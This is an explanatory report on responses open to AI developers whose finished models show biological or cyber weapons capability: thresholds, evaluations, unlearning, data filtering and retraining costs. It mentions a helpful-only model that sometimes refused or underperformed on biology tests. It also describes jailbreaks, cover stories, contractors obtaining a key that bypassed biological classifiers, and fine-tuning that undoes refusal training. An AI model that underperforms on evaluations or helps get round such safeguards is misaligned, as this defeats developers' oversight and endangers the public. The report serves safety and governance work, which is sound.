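# Retraining, unlearning, safeguards or shelving: what to do when a finished AI model proves dangerous

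## How a finished model comes to be judged dangerous

Retraining, unlearning, safeguards and shelving are the four broad responses open to a company that has built a large AI model and then finds that it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Developers choose the text that a model learns from, but they find out what it can do mostly by testing it once it exists, so they tend to discover the danger after they have spent most of the money.

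### How developers build a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and fairly simple arithmetic that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights start as random values, and a training program adjusts them step by step. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the program feeds the model very large amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). To predict the next token well in a virology paper, a model has to learn some virology, and it can acquire a hazardous capability in this way without anyone asking for it.

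*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run small enough to follow. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of general text, then trained them on another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of high-quality and specialised material. They call this second phase annealing, while other developers call it "midtraining". The commercial models that worry people are far bigger but are trained in much the same order.

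Post-training comes next. It turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that uses tools and carries out tasks. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse some requests. O'Brien and colleagues skipped it because they only wanted short answers to quiz questions. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through training, and can resume training from any of them. This is useful after a crash, and might also be useful when a model proves dangerous, provided that some checkpoint dates from before the model learned the dangerous material.

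Developers rarely train on completely raw text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" in its public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, yet it still treats that model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does not specify there whether the classifiers removed any hazardous biology. Data filtering in the narrower sense that matters for choosing between remedies means removing text on a hazardous subject before the model learns from it. Data is "unfiltered" if this has not been done, even if it has been cleaned in other ways.

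Anthropic has tried, to a limited extent, to work out in advance when a model will be dangerous. An early version of its safety policy called for evaluations with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin between the model under test and a larger one that might be dangerous. In October 2024 the company conceded that its techniques could not predict that margin with confidence, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The difficulty remains, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company still declines to give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

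Serious testing also tends to come near the end of development for a practical reason. The most informative tests have skilled people work with the model for hours or days. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed one of Anthropic's biological assessments, pointed out how much that assessment depended on human-intensive evaluations. An early checkpoint that cannot yet hold a conversation or run a program would do badly in such a test for reasons unrelated to biology. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations on a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on November 9. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research rather than weapons risks, but the dates give an idea of how little time there is between a finding and a planned launch.

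### Where developers draw the line

A hazard threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add protections or hold back a model. Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and it revised one of its two biological and chemical thresholds in May 2026.

The lower of the two thresholds, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon, one with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and use it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. This is worrying because many more people have that kind of degree than have the skills to build a weapon unaided.

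CB-2 concerns new weapons, and its threshold is much higher. The model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that inventing them now requires. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, trying to design, check, produce and spread an agent that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The model meets the threshold if it lets that team succeed where, with only the best AI models of 2023, it would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Without that fixed baseline, a developer could approve each new model for being only slightly better than the last.

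OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses two levels, High and Critical, and applies them to several kinds of harm. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes alongside a model.) In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes a Critical model in plain language as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet that description. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", one of which covers harmful help to novices. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, the company warned that revisions over the following few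 months might reach that level. Some advance warning is therefore possible, at least when a developer is improving a model it already knows well.

For models that cross the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic lists protections around the model: classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, paid searches for weaknesses, and security for the weights. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early. Neither list mentions retraining the model or removing the capability.

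The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing this work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours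 without the model. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a small variation on existing work for something new. On this evidence, the model saves experts a great deal of labour but does not replace them, and CB-2 is about replacement. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, though he would like to know what higher number would have changed it.

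Developers usually say that they are "treating" a model as dangerous, which can express caution rather than proof. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* used similar language for a model that the company decided to treat as High capability in biology and chemistry.

### Who can reach the model

How much a dangerous capability matters depends on who can access it and how. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that the company offers in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos is available to organisations that have applied for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

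Most people are service users, who reach the model only through the developer's app or programming interface. They can only send it text or files and read what comes back. The developer sees the traffic, can block a request or an answer, and can close an account. A malicious service user therefore needs either a convincing cover story or a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or disguising a request to get past the protections. Cover stories are a real problem. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of weapons-relevant use between December 2025 and August 2026. Two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses, which some scientists do for legitimate reasons. Anthropic said that intent is hard to establish, and that research efforts linked to hostile states "routinely evade our access controls".

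A fine-tuning customer has more access. Fine-tuning is brief extra training on chosen examples, and some developers sell it as a service. The customer supplies the examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model through the usual interface. The developer can still inspect the examples and watch what the customer does afterwards. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may also change a protection that consists of a trained habit, such as refusing certain questions.

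A weight holder has a copy of the model's weights. Anyone can get one if the developer releases an open-weight model, which people may download, change and run themselves, but a closed model's weights have to be stolen. Either way, the weight holder can fine-tune the model as much as their computers allow, with no classifier to block them and nobody monitoring them, and the developer cannot take the copy back. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the defining challenge for open-weight safety, and say open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability.

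Anthropic's policy follows roughly the same divisions. For CB-1, it recommends that every frontier developer argue separately that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely. For CB-2, the recommendation also covers weights modified after theft. Theft is a risk before launch too, because developers first use models internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out protections for research and internal deployment before those for release.

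### The remedies, and how researchers test them

Retraining means training the model again on filtered data, either from the start or from an earlier checkpoint. The new model should never learn the hazardous subject, but the developer has to repeat some or all of the work.

In unlearning, the developer tries to get a similar result without full retraining by changing the finished model's weights. The aim is to remove the chosen capability and keep the rest.

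Deployment safeguards leave the dangerous capability in the model but guard against harm from it. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers, monitoring, vetting users, and securing the weights. Withholding a model can mean delaying its release by a few weeks, releasing it only to a restricted group, withdrawing it after launch, or shelving it permanently.

Someone using a model through the developer's service may be unable to tell whether it lacks a dangerous capability or has safeguards that block it. The difference is large for someone who has the weights, because classifiers and account checks run on the developer's computers and don't come with the model. Much of the research on retraining and unlearning therefore examines whether a missing capability stays missing once someone starts changing the weights.

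An unlearning method typically uses two sets of examples, a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. Without a retain set, a method could remove the unwanted material by damaging the whole model. To detect such damage, researchers also test the model's general abilities before and after unlearning.

The standard way to check whether a capability is really gone is a relearning test, in which testers fine-tune the model on the removed subject and see how quickly the capability returns. If it returns after a handful of examples, it had probably been suppressed rather than removed. O'Brien and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test, fine-tuning each of their models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of 16 passages. Some runs changed every weight, while others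 changed only a small set of added weights. They also fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopaedia text, because a customer fine-tuning a model for a purpose unrelated to biology might restore a capability by accident.

Such a test measures tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the removed capability back. There is no agreed unit. Papers report steps, tokens or examples, which do not convert neatly into one another. O'Brien and colleagues say that attackers can consistently undo earlier techniques within several hundred steps, often fewer.

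All this requires a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing a weapons exam. Researchers use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. The usual one is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote about laboratory techniques and biological processes closely related to weapons work but safe to publish. It comes with a forget set of 24,453 documents, which O'Brien and colleagues also used for their relearning test.

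Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent, which is the target for perfect removal. A score well below that would suggest that the model can still identify the right answer but avoids it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50 percent, which leaves a fairly narrow range in which to see an effect. Because multiple choice also rewards test-taking tricks, they report a second, "cloze" version, in which the model completes the answer without seeing the options. The two versions sometimes give different results.

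There is a larger gap between what WMDP measures and what the thresholds describe. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 by watching trained people attempt long, difficult projects with the model's help. A quiz about laboratory techniques tests one thing needed to succeed at such projects, but it measures little of the planning, the troubleshooting or the judgement that Anthropic found lacking. A model that drops to 25 percent on WMDP-Bio has lost something relevant, but the benchmark cannot show whether it has lost enough to fall back below CB-1.

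## Checking the finding before choosing a remedy

The developer first has to find out whether the result is real. Retraining a large model because of a faulty test wastes months of computing, while ignoring a sound test could give a capable assistant to someone building a weapon. The developer then needs to know who can already access the model, and whether the hazard lies in a body of knowledge or in a general skill, because knowledge is much easier to remove. It also needs to lock some things down while it investigates, ideally from the first day.

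### From a benchmark score to a person at a bench

The first sign of danger usually comes from an automated test, because these are inexpensive to run. In September 2026, Anthropic reported typically mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions with images, on which experts average 0.221. It also passed the company's threshold of 0.80 on two long virology tasks. In another test, the model had to design DNA orders that would get past the screening at DNA-synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten, and Anthropic doubts that scores on this test show whether the designs would work.

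Scores like these can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's abilities. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not treat differences of that size as meaningful, and one should not be grounds for scrapping a training run. Rerunning the test with more attempts and a second implementation is far less expensive than discarding that training.

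Tests can also understate how dangerous a model is. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a weapons test however capable it is, so testers use a "helpful-only" version without the refusal training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on Anthropic's biology tasks.

Anthropic also asks specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the choice of one expert can change the overall finding.

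All of this measures the model, or experts' opinions of it, whereas CB-1 is about what a person can do with the model's help. The most direct way to measure that is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM assistance for novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.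 Participants received goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so. No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8 percent of the model group succeeding against 55.3 percent of the others, and about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to well over a doubling. People with models tended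 to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices have difficulty noticing such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Models help novices much more with on-screen work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models of roughly the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline, and the models working alone often did better still. A high benchmark score therefore shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, and probably that a novice can extract it, but not that the novice can then keep cells alive.

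The laboratory trial now offers some reassurance, but only about the models of mid-2025. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although troubleshooting a cell culture depends partly on looking at it.

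Models have also improved a great deal since then. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work in which current models accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

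The trial's lasting value is probably the baseline it provides for later trials of newer models. About one novice in fifteen finished the core tasks without AI, far fewer than experts had forecast. A later result could also be roughly translated into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the study with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

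A developer cannot run such a trial between finishing a model and launching it. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during that time. The researcher suggests running trials about twice a year, on a schedule separate from launches, to check whether developers are still interpreting the quick tests correctly.

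### "Crossed" and "could not be ruled out"

Developers therefore usually have to act on a weaker finding. Anthropic later explained that it added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could seriously help people with basic scientific training. That finding reflects the limits of the tests and does not establish that the model had crossed a threshold.

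Work at Amazon shows how much the two can differ. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, some with an unreleased model and some with ordinary web search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were written with the model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, at rates from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. If Amazon had relied on that screening signal alone, it would have had to treat all four domains as dangerous.

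Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model helped only if people's plans showed a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when they planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added adversarial examples to the model's training, updated its content filter and ran the test again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The test could confirm only that experts thought the plans were better, since nobody carried them out. Cyber findings are often easier to settle, because testers can see whether an exploit takes over the test machine.

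An unresolved finding justifies measures that the developer can reverse, such as classifiers, a smaller group of users, a short delay or more testing. If the alarm proves false, the developer can loosen the classifiers, although some customers will have lost patience. The money spent on retraining can't be recovered, so a developer should want much stronger evidence that the model has crossed the danger threshold before paying for it.

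Publishing weights is the big exception. According to an argument on METR's site, a few months of raised risk may be tolerable if the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards, but that reasoning does not apply to releases nobody can roll back. A finding that the developer cannot rule out is therefore enough reason to hold back an open-weight release, even if it is not enough reason to rebuild the model.

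The severity of the possible harm also matters. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It still restricted access to some dual-use biology, and did the same for Mythos 5.1.

If Anthropic puts the protections for a threshold in place early, it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. That is reasonable if those protections are the only remedy under consideration, but a decision to retrain would depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is left unresolved.

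### Knowledge or skill

Much of the dangerous knowledge in virology is experimental results. It is very hard to deduce from general principles which cell line works or which change makes a virus spread more easily. Somebody had to run the experiment and write it up, so the knowledge is in a fairly small number of papers and protocols that a developer can at least roughly identify. A model that is never trained on them has few other ways to learn their contents, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments broadly support this.

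Hacking, by contrast, draws on ordinary programming skills. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to work out what the code does and compare that with what the programmer intended, just as it would to fix a bug. Writing an exploit is also programming. Removing documents that teach attack techniques might slow a model down, but the most worrying ability is finding flaws that nobody knows about, which no document describes. To remove that ability, a developer would have to remove a good deal of the model's skill at programming and reasoning, which is much of what customers pay for.

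Unlearning seems to have trouble removing harmful uses of a subject while keeping harmless ones, though the evidence is somewhat indirect. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity. Four models were trained on both halves of each pair, and four unlearning methods were then used to try to remove only the harmful half. One simple method, gradient ascent, pushes the model away from the harmful text while continuing to train it on the benign text. On the smallest model, it cut the overlap with harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match, but it also cut the overlap with benign answers from 0.70 to 0.09. Across the whole benchmark, the unlearned models separated the two uses much less well than a model never trained on the harmful half. These were small and medium-sized models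 reproducing written answers, so the result applies more to unlearning hacking advice than to unlearning the ability to break into a system.

A developer may have more control over which tasks a model practices. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic deliberately avoided training that model on cyber tasks, and that it cannot chain exploits as Mythos 5 can. Yet Anthropic presented it as equal to or better than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on many practical tasks. Some of the cyber skill may therefore come from specific training that a developer can leave out. It is hard to say how much, because Mowshowitz also suggests that Opus 5 lacks some qualities of a larger model. Anthropic still applies cyber safeguards to Opus 5.

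If the hazard is a general skill, retraining on filtered documents is a poor use of money, and unlearning will probably either miss the skill or damage the model. A developer could repeat post-training with fewer offensive hacking exercises, but should expect the model to be worse at hacking, not harmless. Apart from that, the developer has to rely on safeguards or withhold the model. If the hazard is specialist knowledge, all four remedies remain options.

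Real findings often mix knowledge and skill. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at choosing scenarios and planning logistics, and filtering virology out of the training data would not remove those strengths. A CB-2 finding also looks more like skill than a CB-1 finding does, because a new weapon, like an unknown software flaw, is not in the literature. One rough check is to give an older, weaker model the relevant papers and repeat the evaluation. If it nearly catches up, the newer model's advantage was mostly knowledge. Even then, filtering out that knowledge may not be enough, because a model with web search can often find papers that its developer filtered out.

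### Who can already reach the model

An unreleased model may already have many users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that its biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often not well enough to stop even a CB-1 threat actor. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

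Anthropic then had another model search the old transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key that let them reach Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

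The developer needs a list of everyone with access to the model, including staff, contractors, outside evaluators and pilot customers, and of every machine that holds a copy of the weights. It should also check whether its older models have the same capability. If one already on sale does, shelving the new model achieves little. If that older model's weights are public, no remedy applied to the new model will recall them.

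### What to lock down meanwhile

The developer first stops any planned publication of the weights and any transfer to partners, because these can't be undone. It also pauses fine-tuning services and distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's outputs and may pick up the hazard.

The developer next closes the routes on that list that it doesn't need, cancels old keys, and turns on classifiers and logging for the remaining routes, including internal tools. Testers still need the helpful-only version, but it is also the most dangerous copy in the company, so only a few named people should have access to it, on machines that record what they do. Much of this has to be in place beforehand. The trial author writing for METR thinks recent weapons classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

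The developer should also keep early checkpoints, the training data and a record of the order in which training used it, all of which it might otherwise delete to save space. Without them, the developer may only be able to retrain the model from the start.

Two invented cases show how the answers combine. In the first, a company plans to publish a model's weights and finds that the model scores far above experts on virology tests. In the second, a company that sells access to its model only through its own service finds that the model can break into well-protected test systems unaided.

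| | Biology finding, open release planned | Cyber finding, service only |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Not ruled out; no trial with people yet | Crossed; the exploits worked |
| Knowledge or skill? | Mostly specialist knowledge | Mostly general skill |
| Who can reach it? | Staff and two outside evaluators | Staff, contractors and pilot customers |
| Lock down now | The weights and all early checkpoints | Contractor and pilot access; logging on everywhere |
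| Poor choices | Publishing with refusal training or classifiers as the main protection | Filtering out hacking documents; unlearning |
| Remedies left | Hold the weights and test further; if confirmed, retrain on filtered data, or unlearn if the result survives relearning tests; otherwise offer a guarded service or shelve the model | Safeguards, vetted users only, or delay; perhaps repeat post-training with fewer offensive exercises |

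## Retraining from filtered data: the steps, the compute and the calendar

If a model is dangerous because of its specialist knowledge, the developer can train a replacement on data with most of that knowledge filtered out. The developer first builds and tests a filter, runs it over the whole training corpus, and finds other text to replace what was removed. The developer then pretrains a new model from random weights, repeats post-training, and repeats the evaluations in which the original model proved dangerous.

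### Building the filter

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of such a filter. It has two stages because most pages in a web corpus have nothing to do with biology, and running even a small neural network over all of them would waste compute.

The first stage is a plain text search of each document for terms on a list of 6,178. To make the list, the researchers had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific keywords from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set, then confirm that each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. Documents with fewer than two terms, about 92 percent of the pretraining corpus, go straight into the training data.

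The list misses very little but flags a lot of harmless text. On a set of labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. This is unsurprising, since the list includes terms like "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". Flagged documents then go to a classifier based on a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, which estimates the probability that a passage is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they removed a document if any passage in it scored above 0.0105, about a one percent chance. A version with the threshold at 0.5 removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, while the keyword list alone removed 8.42 percent.

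The classifier learned from 198,184 labelled documents. The expert-labelled ones were almost all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them alone might have missed the same facts in a lecture or a news story. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled. They could use expert labels that already existed, but a developer worried about another hazard may have to commission the equivalent of the WMDP datasets and questions, which cost more than $200,000 to make. Their corpus was English text. A commercial developer would also need to filter other languages, and images if its model learns from them.

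Removing whole documents is rather crude, because a long and useful document may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They labelled their examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and used about 600 features that concerned medicine. Running the tool over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. On web documents, this classifier scored 0.894 on a combined measure of recall and precision, where 1 is perfect. One built on the larger, general-purpose ModernBERT-Large scored 0.812. During pretraining, they either left the medical tokens in the text without training the new model to predict them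 or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models trained this way kept more knowledge of biology than models trained with whole documents removed.

Checking the classifier against labelled documents shows only whether it recognises the ones to remove. To find out whether removing them changes what a model can do, the developer has to compare small models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Developers already settle most training decisions this way. The Allen Institute for AI worked out the recipe for its open model Olmo 3 on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to one of 32 billion (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

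Hazardous capabilities are harder to study in small models, which may not have them. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly for this reason, and even then their models below 1.8 billion weights were too weak for medical exam questions. So a small trial can reveal that a filter does nothing, but it can't confirm that the full-sized model will fall below a hazard threshold. The developer will find out whether it does only during or after the expensive full-sized run, so it makes sense to test checkpoints and stop early if the hazardous knowledge is still appearing.

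### Cleaning the corpus and replacing the lost text

O'Brien and colleagues calculated that building their two-stage filter and running it on the entire corpus took 0.83 percent as much computation as training one model. Generating labels and rewritten papers with Llama models used about two-thirds of the filter's total. Running the finished classifier over the corpus used about 0.25 percent as much computation as training the model.

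Filtering looks larger relative to training when measured in chip time instead of operations. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or 2,880 chip-hours. Training a model took 15,632 chip-hours, so filtering used about 18 percent as much chip time. The keyword search probably explains some of the difference, because it runs on ordinary processors and the researchers didn't count those operations. A small classifier may also use the chips inefficiently.

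The compute for filtering matters less for a large model, because it depends only on the amount of text, while the compute for training also grows with the size of the model. For a developer with 30 trillion tokens, about 55 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues had, the same pipeline would need about 157,000 chip-hours, or a little over three days on 2,000 chips. Designing the filter, labelling examples and agreeing on the threshold would take longer.

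The developer then has to replace the text it removed. The keyword list alone removed more than 8 percent of the documents, many of them scientific, leaving less text and much less biology to train on. O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. They also repeated a small part of the data so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens. Using the keyword list alone in both phases of training lowered the average score on general benchmarks by about half a point. Models filtered with the classifier in at least one phase scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model.

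The removed documents need to be stored securely or deleted, because a good filter collects the most dangerous text in the corpus in one place. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they removed.

### The compute bill

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, uses a simple formula to price a training run. Denain and Wu (2026) set it out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

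Cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour, so dividing the total number of operations by it gives chip-hours.

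Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 25 percent utilization it completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A run of Grok 4's size would therefore need about 562 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.1 billion, and with 200,000 chips it would take 117 days.

The price and the utilization are both guesses. Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3 for the price and 15 to 35 percent for utilization. They assume much lower utilization for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers raises the peak speed by about half. The table below shows how much these assumptions matter for the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

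| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Cost | Days on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% utilization, $2 an hour | 562 million | $1.1 billion | 117 |
| 35% utilization, $1.50 an hour | 401 million | $0.6 billion | 84 |
| 15% utilization, $3 an hour | 936 million | $2.8 billion | 195 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 25% utilization, $2 an hour | 367 million | $0.7 billion | 77 |
| One-fifth of the FLOP at 10% utilization for reinforcement learning, the rest at 25%, $2 an hour | 730 million | $1.5 billion | 152 |

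Ettinger and colleagues reached about 41 percent utilization, above the top of that range, but on only 1,024 chips. A developer that owns its chips may also pay less than these rental prices. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that estimates based on cloud rental were, on average, about twice those based on energy and the depreciation of owned hardware.

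Many models are much cheaper to retrain than this. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. By the formula, retraining it would cost about $340 million and take 35 days under the main assumptions. The newest models may cost far more, but developers rarely publish the size of their runs. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would cost $5.6 billion under the same assumptions. It would take 167 days at the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s.

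The leading companies can afford that cost. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $1.1 billion run would equal about ten days of that spending.

Retraining also costs much less than developing the model did. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The equivalent figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went on work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that developers want to be sure their methods are right before they commit to a long run. A developer whose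 finished model proves dangerous already has a working recipe and can reuse most of it. But filtering changes the mixture of training data, so the developer should repeat some of the small experiments on that mixture.

### The calendar

A developer can shorten the pretraining run, up to a point, by spending more on compute. With 700,000 chips instead of 200,000, the run in the main example would take 33 days, if the developer were willing to divert that many chips from customers and from its next model. The steps before and after pretraining are harder to speed up.

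Ettinger and colleagues published a calendar for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, a much smaller model. The work took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, at a notional cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining, including midtraining and a stage that taught the model to handle long documents, took 47 days. Post-training took another nine, although it used far less computation. The team tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step adjusts the weights) for a day and a half, then spent about 12 hours comparing the results. The next stage needed only 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The team then spent five days on reinforcement learning, losing at least one to faults, and later continued that stage for 21 more days to improve the model.

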